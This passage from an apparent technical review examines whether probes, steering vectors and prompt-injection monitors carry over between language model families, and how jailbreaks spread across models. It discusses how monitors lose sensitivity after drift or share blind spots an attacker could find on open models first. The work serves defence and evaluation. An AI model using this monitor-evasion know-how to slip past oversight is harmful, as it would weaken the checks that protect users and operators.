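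Across 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers when a single rotation mapped the vector from one model to the other, and 0.85 with the best linear map. In late layers, the correlations were 0.72 with the rotation and 0.78 with the linear map. When the researchers fitted the rotation to mismatched words, the correlation was zero or slightly negative. This is a strong control because it uses the same fitting procedure and the same vectors.

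They also moved word vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL 2B, which processes images as well as text. They joined two photos side by side and, in one half, added a vector meant to replace the object there with another. In 92% of tests, Qwen3-VL's output named the new object for that half only. With a mismatched rotation, this never happened. Because the effect was confined to one half of the picture, it is hard to attribute to a general disturbance of the model.

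Words are a favourable case because Murphy and Brostow could fit each rotation between language models on thousands of matched word vectors. Nobody has that many matched injection vectors for two models, so an engineer would have to use a map fitted to ordinary text or words and hope that it also worked for the injection direction.

The choice of layers can affect the result as much as the choice of map. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Their method, MATCHA, predicts each layer of one model from a combination of several layers of the other, with weights that depend on the prompt. The other methods include pairing layers at the same relative depth, weighting layers by their CKA similarity, and optimal transport, which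 matches two sets of features so that the total difference between them is as small as possible.

The table covers pairs of models of similar size. The middle column gives the share of test prompts whose mapped activation was closest to the receiving model's activation for the same prompt. The last column gives the AUROC of a transferred probe that detects wrong answers to trivia questions.

| Method | Correct prompt found | Probe AUROC |
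|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 83.3% | 0.683 |
| Same relative depth | 72.7% | 0.646 |
| CKA weights | 54.4% | 0.549 |
| Command-V (same relative depth, separate linear maps) | 54.1% | 0.589 |
| Optimal transport | 3.0% | 0.642 |

The CKA and relative-depth versions use the same training procedure and differ only in how they match layers. The CKA version's probe was barely better than guessing, so someone who tried only that version might conclude that the models had little in common. Optimal transport (last row) almost never found the correct prompt, yet its probes worked about as well as those moved by relative depth, so overall fit is again a poor guide to whether a map transfers a particular signal.

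Sudakov and colleagues also transferred steering vectors for refusal, and MATCHA again did best. Their main comparison included no steering and the model's own vector as baselines, but not random directions.

A map between models can also preserve which text an activation came from without preserving the activation's effect on behaviour. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a learned projection matched activations to the right text 45% to 50% of the time for three pairs of models, well above chance. The researcher also inserted projected activations into models as they generated text, and concluded that the transfer depended on the models' design and did not carry meaning from one model to another.

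### When random directions work too

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, ran the fullest set of controls on steering between families. Syed fine-tuned four small models (1 to 3 billion parameters), one each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on the same set of about 6,000 examples of insecure code. On 115 test prompts, the original models each put unrequested code into their answers four times, and the fine-tuned models each did so 43 to 76 times.

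For each model, Syed subtracted the average activation before fine-tuning from the average after it, at the final layer, and steered the fine-tuned model away from the resulting direction. Syed also mapped each direction into the other three models by ridge regression. Every vector that had an effect faced three controls of the same length:

- a random direction
- a direction perpendicular to the real one
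- a direction from the wrong layer, or from the wrong source model in the tests between families

A vector passed only if every control had less than half the vector's effect. The table shows how many of 115 answers contained unwanted code.

| Vector from | Model steered | Before | After | Controls at least half as effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 70 | 32 | None |
| Llama | Llama | 83 | 32 | None |
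| Ministral | Ministral | 55 | 17 | None |
| Gemma | Gemma | 49 | 28 | Random, in one run of four |
| Gemma | Qwen | 70 | 27 | Random, wrong source |
| Qwen | Llama | 79 | 33 | All three |
| Gemma | Llama | 79 | 56 | All three |
| Qwen | Ministral | 55 | 30 | Random, perpendicular |
| Gemma | Ministral | 55 | 35 | All three |
| Ministral | Llama | 82 | 69 | All three |

Within a single model, the real direction removed unwanted code from between 21 and 51 answers. Syed reports that random and perpendicular directions changed at most two answers, although Gemma's one failed run must be an exception. Of the 12 vectors mapped between families, six removed it from between 13 and 46 answers, but a random direction achieved at least half of the effect in all six cases, and a perpendicular one did so in five. The other six mapped vectors changed at most one answer.

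With Qwen's vector, Llama gave 46 fewer answers containing code, compared with 51 fewer with its own vector. Given the control results, this similarity is not good evidence that the two models share a direction.

Random directions barely affected Llama in one test but affected it strongly in another. Syed suggests that the receiving model may be sensitive to any disturbance near its misalignment direction. A simpler explanation is that the random directions differed in length between the two tests. Syed didn't scale the vectors to a fixed length, and each random direction had the length of the vector it was compared with. If the mapped vectors were longer than Llama's own, the random directions matched to them would also have had a stronger effect. Length might also explain why no mapped vector affected Gemma, since a vector strong enough for Llama might be too weak for Gemma. Sadeghi and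 Becker had to scale their steering strengths separately for a later Gemma model because its activations were so much larger.

Syed steered at the final layer throughout, which may have made the problem worse. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tested vectors that change the language of a reply, in a small Qwen model and in Llama 3.2 1B, which Syed also used. Steering at the final layer consistently made both models break down into repetition, and random directions disturbed Llama's late layers more easily than Qwen's. A disturbed model might insert less code for reasons unrelated to misalignment, and Syed's measure would count that as an improvement. Syed accepted an effect only if the output remained coherent, but milder disturbance could still have lowered the count.

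These results don't show that the four families lack a common direction for this behaviour. A mapped vector could fail the comparison because a control was half as effective, so some mapped vectors may have had a specific effect on top of a general one. Syed also fitted the maps on the same 115 prompts used to compute and test the directions, which is very little data for activations that each contain thousands of numbers. Better maps might preserve a direction that these lost.

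Mapped directions worked better for detection than for steering. In 11 of the 12 pairs, they distinguished the fine-tuned model's activations from the original's with 72% to 93% accuracy, though the estimates were very uncertain when Gemma was the receiving model. Syed concludes that engineers could use a direction from one family to screen models in another, but not to correct them. Probes also transferred better than steering vectors in Sadeghi and Becker's results.

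### A direction for what a user wants

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) moved a direction from Qwen2.5 3B to Llama 3.1 8B for whether a user wants recognition or criticism, a property closer to reading an instruction. In Kwon's prompts, the user shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. The final sentences are identical, so only the earlier words show which response the user wants. Probes identified this almost perfectly in six models from four families, but three of the models often gave unwanted feedback anyway.

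As in Yu and colleagues' experiments, the signal was detectable at an earlier layer than the one where steering worked. In the Qwen model, a probe at layer 24 was 100% accurate, but steering at that layer raised the share of suitable replies only from 65% to 67%. At layer 28, steering raised it to 100%.

Kwon then fitted a linear map from Qwen to Llama and used it to transfer Qwen's direction to Llama. The mapped direction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with Llama's own direction, and steering with it raised Llama's share of suitable replies from 56% to 100%. Steering with a random direction of the same length raised the share to 69%, about 30% of the gain from the mapped direction.

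The high cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. Kwon fitted the map on prompts from the same experiment, which differed mainly in what the user wanted. A map fitted to turn Qwen's activations for those prompts into Llama's will also tend to turn the difference between the two groups of prompts in Qwen into the matching difference in Llama. This could happen even if the models represented the user's wish in quite different ways. On new prompts, the map predicted Llama's activations worse than guessing their average would have. Kwon calls the result exploratory for this reason.

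Two vectors with a high cosine similarity don't necessarily have the same effect either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested vectors that make a model perform simple tasks, such as naming an object's colour, by moving them between differently worded prompts within each of six models. The cosine between two vectors barely predicted whether one would work in place of the other, and some pairs with cosines above 0.80 transferred with less than 40% accuracy.

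One random direction is also too few for a comparison. Kwon tested 48 in each of two Qwen models. Most had small effects, but the best changed 13 and 15 of 24 replies, compared with 14 and 16 for the real directions. The 69% in Llama could therefore be typical of random directions there, or unusually high or low. Probes for another contrast, between users who want support and users who want solutions, worked in all six models. But in the two models where Kwon tested steering, random directions worked as well as the real ones.

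### Which transfers had a control

The experiments on moving vectors between families differ greatly in what they compared the vectors with.

| Work | What the vector affected | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oozeer and colleagues | Refusal, backdoors | No random direction mentioned in the abstract | Unclear how specific the effect was |
| *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* | Sycophancy | No random or perpendicular direction, according to Syed | Unclear how specific the effect was |
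| Sudakov and colleagues | Refusal | No steering, and the model's own vector | Unclear how specific the effect was |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Saying "I don't know" | Random direction with equal side effect | Transferred vectors mostly stronger |
| Murphy and Brostow | Single words | Rotation fitted to mismatched words | Control had almost no effect |
| Syed | Unwanted code | Random, perpendicular and wrong-source directions | Random at least half as effective in all six working pairs |
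| Kwon | Unwanted feedback | One random direction | Random gave about 30% of the gain |

The early results could still be right despite the missing controls. A random vector is unlikely to produce a behaviour as specific as flattery, so it matters that a sycophancy vector makes Qwen flatter its user. Controls are more important when success means that a model does less of something, because almost any disturbance can have that effect. This applies to defences against injection, which succeed when the agent stops obeying planted commands.

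Yu and colleagues' experiments provide baselines for testing whether a direction carried over from another model reduces injection attacks. In Llama, the model's own Slack direction lowered the attack success rate by 13 percentage points, while a random direction lowered it by 0.4 points. An engineer could map Qwen's Slack direction into Llama, apply it at the same token and strength, and compare the reduction with those two figures. The test would also need to check that the agent still completes its ordinary tasks, because an agent that can no longer act would also fail to carry out injected instructions.

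## What the spread of jailbreaks between models reveals

Jailbreaks often work on models that their writers never tested. If the same prompt misleads both Llama and Qwen, the two models may represent it in similar ways. This idea can be tested without anchors or a map between the models, because both read the same text. But the evidence is indirect, since it shows the models' behavior and not how their activations produce it. It also comes from jailbreaks, not from injections planted in emails or web pages.

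### Similar models and shared weaknesses

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) argue in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* that jailbreaks spread between models because the models share representations, not because of incidental flaws in safety training. They studied 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and first reported the work in June 2025 as *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*.

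To measure similarity, the researchers ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and took the activation at the last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations, called its nearest neighbours. They then divided the number of neighbours that two models had in common by the number that appeared in either model. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, they have 150 different neighbours per prompt between them, so their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Neighbours picked at random would give about 0.005. Like CKA, this measure needs no map between the models.

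Angell and colleagues then applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. Every model answered each prompt ten times, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. The average of the ten scores is the jailbreak's strength on that model. A jailbreak counted as a success if at least one answer scored 0.5 or more. For each pair of models, the researchers used AUROC to measure how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other, then averaged the two directions.

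No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, though that group contains only six models, or 15 pairs. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer, and that models from the same family tended to be more similar. Family membership could therefore explain part of the relation. The relation may also be stronger because the researchers used the layer depth that predicted transfer best.

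An audience member objected that a model would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way before and after refusal training, but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible, but argued that harmless prompts are a weaker measure of similarity for this purpose, so a correlation found with them is the stronger result.

A high AUROC doesn't require shared representations either. If some jailbreaks are stronger than others against every model, a jailbreak's strength on one model will predict its success on any other. That would explain why some dissimilar pairs of models have high AUROCs.

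### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues also made models more similar and measured transfer again. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from another family on 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's safety training, they included its own refusals of harmful requests in the training data, but none of the teacher's answers to such requests.

They did this with three pairs of models. Similarity rose most when Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen2.5 14B, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked more often on the teacher. Angell described the gain as somewhat marginal, but larger for the biggest models. Jailbreaks designed for the student also transferred better after the training.

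The fixed set of jailbreaks and the teacher stayed the same, so the transfer rate could rise only because a different selection of those prompts now worked on the student. Suppose 100 jailbreaks work on a student and 30 of them also work on its teacher, a transfer rate of 30%. If the student learns to resist 40 that the teacher already resists, 60 still work on the student, and 30 of those work on the teacher. The transfer rate is now 50%, although no jailbreak has become more effective against either model.

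Something similar happened with one jailbreak that asks the model to play a character. Its average strength on Qwen2.5 7B started at almost 0.9 and fell sharply as Qwen learned from Llama 3.1 8B, which was much more resistant. This is surprising because Qwen was not trained on any of Llama's refusals. It suggests that a student model can pick up its teacher's pattern of strengths and weaknesses from harmless text.

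It is less clear that the similarity of the models' activations causes the transfer. Training a student model to imitate another changes how it writes and behaves as well as how it represents prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. When someone asked whether any further training might have had the same effect, Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell. Training the same student on answers from an unrelated model would help settle this. In 2025 the researchers wrote that the added similarity "causally" improves transfer, and in the abstract of the 2026 version they wrote that raising it "systematically" increases transfer.

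### Changes to text and changes to activations

Gupta and colleagues showed mathematically that an attack on the text can work on two models while an attack on the activations works on only one. The 2026 version of their work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports experiments on real models, and the results mostly follow this pattern.

| What the attack changes | Models | Does it transfer? |
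|---|---|---|
| Text | Separately developed language models | Yes, to varying degrees |
| Text | Vision-language models | Yes |
| An image | Vision-language models | Rarely |
| Internal representations | Separately developed language models | Rarely |
| Internal representations | Fine-tuned versions of one model | Yes |

Vision-language models are language models with an added component that turns images into activations. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 of these models and found it extremely difficult to create image jailbreaks that transferred between them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* attributes this to each model having its own way of converting images, which nobody has aligned with the others. A change to an image therefore acts much like a direct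 change to the activations, and pushes different models in unrelated directions.

Changes made directly to a language model's internal representation of a prompt could jailbreak the model they were designed for, but not models developed separately. However, their success on the original model varied a lot from run to run, which the researchers say limits their conclusions about language models.

Internal changes did transfer among 13 versions of one three-billion-parameter Llama model, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving copies along the way. Many worked as well on another version as on the one they came from. For the same text, the activations of two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for separately developed models. This fits the evidence that many probes keep working after fine-tuning.

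Similar layouts alone were not enough for transfer. CKA, which measures how similar the layouts are, was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions, but ranged from about 0.4 to as high as 0.99 for separately developed models. Two separately developed models could therefore score almost as high as the fine-tuned versions and still have nearly perpendicular activations. These scores came from only 100 texts, and CKA can be too high with so few unless it is corrected for sample size. Aligning the models' representations restored transfer, both for image jailbreaks and for internal attacks on language models.

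A jailbreak that works on two models is also hard to interpret, because it can work for a different reason in each. The same is true of a planted command that fails on both. A request framed as fiction might weaken the harmfulness signal in one model, but leave it intact in another and strengthen that model's tendency to continue the story. Ball and colleagues found signs that different jailbreaks exploit a common mechanism inside one model, but that mechanism need not be the same in every model.

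Jailbreaks made of short nonsense strings are somewhat better evidence that different models share a mechanism. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) relates their transfer between models to how they shift activations relative to a model's refusal direction. Similarity in meaning between prompts was only weakly related to transfer. Refusal directions therefore seem to work similarly in several models. But each model has its own refusal direction, so the result doesn't show that a map between two models' activations would take one model's direction to the other's.

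### Defences that work on similar models

An engineer can also compare models by their replies, without access to their activations. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, did this for 82 models from 24 providers, using one text-embedding model to turn each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its content. Two models count as close if their replies to the same prompts have similar lists. Because the same embedding model produces all the lists, they share coordinates from the start.

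The defence was a single example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, the researchers tried 220 such examples, kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks, and then used it on other models. The further apart two models were, the less a defence chosen for one helped the other. The rank correlation was −0.88 when replies were judged by checking for standard refusal phrases, and −0.82 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

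The relation looks stronger in these correlations than it is for individual pairs, because Helm and colleagues averaged the results within ten distance groups before calculating the correlations. The strength of the correlation also depended on how they measured distance. When they reduced the comparison to two dimensions, it was only −0.44 by the first judge, which could easily be due to chance.

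For the 30 models where the comparison was possible, a defence from the most similar model lowered the jailbreak success rate by 32.7 percentage points, and a defence from another model by the same provider lowered it by 28.6. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, so the advantage shrank from 4.1 points to 0.9.

Giving every model the same well-chosen example would have worked about as well as matching defences to models. On the 15 models that received every defence, the most similar model's defence lowered the attack success rate by 27.6 points, and the best single example lowered it by 28.2. By the second judge's scores, both lowered it by 15.0 points. Nobody would have known the best example in advance, but the result suggests that some examples help almost any model.

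The defences also made models refuse harmless requests. In the models for which Helm and colleagues chose the examples, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 73% to 41% according to the first judge and from 68% to 47% according to the second. Successful jailbreaks on new attacks fell by about as much as answers to harmless prompts. Similar models may therefore respond alike to a general nudge towards refusal without sharing any signal that distinguishes a jailbreak from an ordinary request.

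An experiment on Gemma 3 4B is another reason not to infer too much from behaviour. Helm and colleagues ran the model with 100 different system prompts, and the jailbreak success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. The weights were the same every time, so a large difference in vulnerability doesn't require a different set of internal directions.

### Shared data, safety training or persuasive prompts

Models may share weaknesses because they learned from similar data. According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that different image classifiers learn similar fragile patterns from their data, so an attack that exploits those patterns works on many of them. Language models learn from overlapping web text and could pick up common patterns in the same way. If so, a map between models might well carry the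 relevant signals from one to another.

Shared ancestry has a similar effect. In *One Leak Away* (2025), probes on the activations of a Llama 2 chat model predicted with about 75% accuracy which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version of that model. The researchers had left this version out of the probes' training.

Similar safety training could produce shared weaknesses even in models that represent prompts differently. Developers train their models to refuse many of the same kinds of request and may leave the same gaps, so a jailbreak that none of the models had learned to refuse would work on several of them. The student models are some evidence that this isn't the full explanation, since their weaknesses changed even though their training included none of the teacher's refusals. The small or missing advantage of same-provider defences also counts slightly against it, because one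 provider's models probably share more of their safety training. But a provider's methods can change a great deal between an old small model and a new large one.

Some jailbreaks may transfer between models simply because they are persuasive. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks built around a persona transferred far more often than those that encode the request in a cipher. They take this as a sign that natural-language attacks exploit a shared representation space, while ciphers depend on quirks of each model. However, a persona gives any model trained to be helpful a plausible reason to comply, whereas a cipher works only on a model that can decode it. Differences in decoding ability could therefore explain much of the gap in transfer rates.

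Shared patterns from training are a better explanation than persuasion for why nonsense strings transfer between models. Persuasion can't explain it, since the strings contain no argument. Angell also suggested that different attacks may work through different mechanisms.

The results for the 20 models could help separate a jailbreak's general strength from the effect of similarity between models. For each jailbreak and target model, one could predict success from the jailbreak's average strength on the other models, then check whether adding its strength on the model most similar to the target improves the prediction. If it doesn't, the spread of these jailbreaks gives little reason to think that similar models represent them alike.

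## Reusing a monitor on a different model

Google and Anthropic both run probes in products whose underlying models change every few months. With each new model, engineers have to decide whether to reuse the old probe or train a new one.

### Probes in production

Google's probes screen users' prompts to Gemini for attempts to get help with cyberattacks, not for prompt injections. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. When a probe averages its scores over a long prompt, a short harmful passage barely changes the result, so one of their new designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead. An old probe could therefore work less well on a new model that accepts longer inputs, even if the direction the probe uses hasn't changed.

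In the system card it published with Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic states that many of its products run "prompt injection probes". These inspect tool results before the model acts and flag content that looks like a planted instruction. Anthropic doesn't specify there whether the probes use Claude's activations, but Kale and Vishwanath cite Anthropic's injection probes as an example of activation monitoring.

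Anthropic tested the probes with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting.

| Model | Without probes | With probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 71% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 9% |

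The probes reduced successful attempts by about the same proportion on three of the models and hardly at all on Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't say whether the four models share a probe or have one each, so we can't tell whether a probe failed to transfer. The counts are also small. Out of 8,000 attempts, successes fell from about 45 to 14 on Opus 5 and from about 36 to 33 on Mythos 5. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate with these figures.

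### A cheap probe in front of a slower check

In a cascade, a first stage that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate check, such as a language model that reads the whole conversation. Because the first stage blocks nothing by itself, far more false alarms are acceptable from it than from a monitor working alone.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give a simple formula for the cost:

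total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Here f is the share of harmless inputs that the first stage sends to the second. The calculation leaves out attacks because they are rare. In the researchers' illustrative figures, a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the model it guards, and a large separate classifier uses 25%. If the probe sends 1% of harmless inputs to the classifier, the total is 0.1% + 0.01 × 25%, or 0.35%. If it sends 5%, the total is 1.35%. Most of the compute therefore depends on the probe's false-positive rate.

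*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade built to protect Claude against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an early version, one language model screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a second model. The first model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second. If the second model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first stage averages 0.33 units across all exchanges and the second averages 0.1, so screening takes up about 77% of the total.

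The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage and combines a probe with a text classifier in the second. It uses about an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade. Eliminating the first stage's compute would have reduced the total only to about a quarter, so the second stage must also have used less compute per exchange or handled fewer exchanges. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Over more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attacker found a jailbreak that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions.

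Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds. It clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Anyone moving the cascade to a new model would have to set both thresholds again.

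Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its stronger classifier alone. They think this is because the two stages make different mistakes. Both stages have to flag an input, so the probe screens out some of the classifier's false alarms. But different mistakes also lead to more missed attacks, because the cascade misses any attack that either stage misses. If each stage misses 10% of attacks, the cascade misses 10% when both miss the same ones and 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) when their misses are independent.

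Unlike in a cascade, either layer of Anthropic's "auto mode" can stop an attack. Probes inspect incoming data, and a classifier blocks dangerous outgoing actions. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. In browser tests, auto mode cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, though Anthropic doesn't separate the effects of the two layers. A probe that loses sensitivity when an engineer moves it to a different model is more dangerous in a cascade than in auto mode, because a cascade's second stage never receives the attacks the probe misses.

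### Five ways to move a monitor

The table runs roughly from the cheapest method to the most expensive.

| Method | What it needs | Where it has worked | Where it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the probe unchanged | The same activation width | Quantized models, and several chat and distilled versions | Many LoRA updates, and different families |
| Realign with a linear map | Unlabelled texts run through both models | Fine-tuned versions, and truthfulness and sentiment across families | Some maps lose small signals |
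| Use anchors | A few hundred unlabelled texts run through the new model | Quiz answers across families, and some probes for unsafe replies | Mathematics on gpt-oss |
| Fit an adapter | Thousands of unlabelled texts, and a shared space built earlier | Nine text properties on OLMo-2 | Five models failed the initial screen |
| Retrain | Labelled examples run through the new model | Injections, on nearly every open model tested | Probes can learn shortcuts in the data |

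Retraining the probe on the new model is the only approach with strong evidence for injection probes. The nearest thing to evidence for the other approaches is *Hidden in Memory*, which studied memory poisoning and found that an alignment step carried part of the signal between model families.

All five methods need the new model's activations, so a customer who uses a closed model only through its provider's interface can't use any of them.

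Reusing a probe unchanged is safest when both models have the same weights. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a probe trained on one would give the same input the same score on the other. It might still need a different threshold, because users of the two products may send different kinds of text.

After fine-tuning, an operator with many probes has to decide which to test first. Duan trained a predictor on information available before an update, such as the type of update and the probe's original performance. In three of four tests on unfamiliar kinds of cases, it ranked the likely damage better than simple averages from past cases. Realignment without labels restored most of the lost performance in Duan's experiments, so it is the obvious first repair for probes that deteriorate.

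Realignment requires activations from both the old model and the new one, so an operator who expects to lose access to a model should save its activations on a fixed set of texts beforehand.

**Anchored probes** don't have this problem, because the new model computes its own anchor activations and the operator has to keep only the texts. But an engineer has to train the probe on distances to anchors from the start, and can't convert an ordinary probe afterwards. An anchored probe also does more arithmetic. Comparing one token's activations with 600 anchors across all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 79 million multiplications, whereas an ordinary probe takes 4,096. This is still about 1% of the model's work for each token.

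Adapters make more sense for an operator with many monitors, because one adapter can serve all of the monitors. Bakker and Louizos contrast their anchors with ACT-ViT, which trains a linear adapter for each new language model and feeds the adapter's output to a network that all the models share. Training the shared network required labelled activations from several models.

Retraining probably takes less work than its place in the table suggests. The old labels remain correct because whether a web page contains a planted command doesn't depend on which model reads it. An engineer can run the old labelled transcripts through the new model, as Dong and colleagues did with base models, and train a probe on the resulting activations. But the transcripts would contain another agent's actions, which may differ from what the new agent would do.

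Labels for whether an agent obeyed an injection can't be reused in this way, and they become harder to collect as models improve. The 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 without probes produced about 45 successes, spread over 13 scenarios, which is very little data for training a probe to detect obedience.

### Why the threshold has to be set again

A probe transferred to a new model can rank attacks above harmless text as well as it did on the original model and still be unusable at its old threshold, because the false-positive rate at that threshold can change. In a million tool outputs, 10,000 of which contain attacks, a 1% false-positive rate produces 9,900 false alarms. If the rate rises to 5% on the new model, the same threshold produces 49,500.

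A small drift is enough to cause this. The table shows the effect of shifting every score by 0.68 standard deviations and leaving the threshold unchanged, again assuming that the scores of attacks and harmless outputs follow bell curves of equal width and that the AUROC is 0.96.

| Change in scores | AUROC | Harmless outputs flagged | False alarms | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 1% | 9,900 | 5,600 |
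| Up | 0.96 | 5% | 49,500 | 8,000 |
| Down | 0.96 | 0.13% | 1,300 | 3,000 |

At one second per check, the upward drift increases the second stage's work from about 4 hours to 16. An operator would notice that quickly. The downward drift is worse for security, and it is harder to notice because the monitor seems to be running more smoothly.

Kale and Vishwanath tested a text-only filter on applications it wasn't trained on. The filter caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent when its threshold was set on the training applications, and 87% when the threshold was set on the new application's own traffic.

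An engineer can set a threshold on a new model by running a sample of normal traffic through it, scoring every item and choosing the value that only 1% of the scores exceed. This needs no labelled attacks. It also works if the new model's scores are stretched as well as shifted, because it depends only on their order.

The sample has to be fairly large. With 1,000 tool outputs, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

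Attacks hidden in the sample push the threshold up. If 1% of the sample is attacks and the engineer sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of the sample, many of the flagged items will be attacks. Under the table's assumptions, the monitor would then catch 47% of attacks instead of 56%. The effect is very small where attacks are as rare as they seem to be on the open web.

### What still has to be tested with attacks

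Setting a threshold to flag 1% of normal traffic fixes the false alarm rate but doesn't measure how many attacks the monitor catches. A probe that assigned scores at random would also flag 1% of normal traffic, and it would catch only 1% of attacks. An engineer therefore has to run some known attacks through the new model before relying on a transferred probe. Two hundred attacks are enough for a rough estimate. If the probe catches 160 of them, the true catch rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 74% and 86%.

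If a monitor gets worse at scoring positive cases above negative ones, resetting its threshold can't fix that. After model updates, the share of high-stakes situations that Duan's median probe caught fell by 12 percentage points, even with the false-positive rate held at 1%.

The test set should also include harmless text that resembles an attack, which may be rare in normal traffic. In familiar applications, Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds to flag 1% of normal tool outputs. The standard probes flagged a median of 22% of harmless look-alikes, compared with 2% for probes trained on matched examples. An operator who checked only normal traffic would have seen little difference between the two types of probe.

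A missed attack matters less if the agent ignores it. In new applications, the agent had ignored most of the attacks that the matched probes missed. For four of the six models, the agent fell for far fewer of the missed attacks than of the caught ones. A new model may fall for different attacks, so anyone reusing a monitor on it needs to check again whether it falls for the ones the monitor misses.

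### If models share the signal, and if they don't

If different models share an injection signal, a company could put most of its effort into one well-tested monitor and use unlabelled text to align each new model to it. Improvements to the monitor would then apply to every product at once.

Models that share a monitor would also share its blind spots. Anthropic points out that a single malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of escaping each of 20 monitors. On average, two miss it, whether or not their blind spots are related. But the chance that all 20 miss it rises from practically zero if the blind spots are unrelated to 10% if they are identical. An attacker could also look for shared blind spots on an open model before trying a closed one.

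If the signal differs from model to model, every release needs its own probe and its own tests. Releases can come quickly. Anthropic published its system card for Opus 5 in July 2026 and the *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 5.5, on September 22. If a team took a month to prepare each probe, a model would go without one for much of its time as the newest version. One advantage is that attackers who beat one monitor would learn less about the others.

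Engineers could test separately trained probes on several models against the same attacks and count how often the probes miss the same ones. They could do this without determining whether the directions match. They would also have to account for attacks that are hard for any detector, such as a command worded like an ordinary business request.

### Carrying over the training data

Training data may be the easiest part of a monitor to reuse on a different model. When Kale and Vishwanath added clean versions of the attacked inputs and harmless inputs that resemble attacks, false alarms on both fell sharply for all six models in applications seen during training, but each model still needed its own probe.

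The same data also helped the text-only filter, which doesn't use a language model. The share of look-alikes it flagged fell from 81% to 4% in familiar applications. The benefit therefore comes from examples that show any classifier which differences to ignore, and doesn't depend on the models having similar activations.

Better data helped less with catching attacks. With a threshold set on normal traffic in familiar applications, the standard probes caught a median of 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. Fitting the probes differently on the same data raised this to 91%, and the matched examples raised it only to 95%. Together, the new fitting method and the matched examples cut the number of second checks at the default threshold from 315,000 to 74,000 per million tool outputs.

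Anthropic's published work on jailbreaks also relies on data that can be reused with other models. Its researchers write a "constitution" describing permitted and forbidden content, then use language models to generate training examples from it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and separate classifiers of several sizes on about 70,000 examples produced this way. For a new model, engineers can keep the constitution and the method of generating examples, and train new classifiers.

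Reusing training data can make separately trained probes miss the same attacks. If every probe is trained on the same six attack templates, all of them may miss a seventh, even if each model represents injections in its own way. Varying the attacks between training sets would reduce this risk, but it would also take more work than reusing the same data.

### Text classifiers

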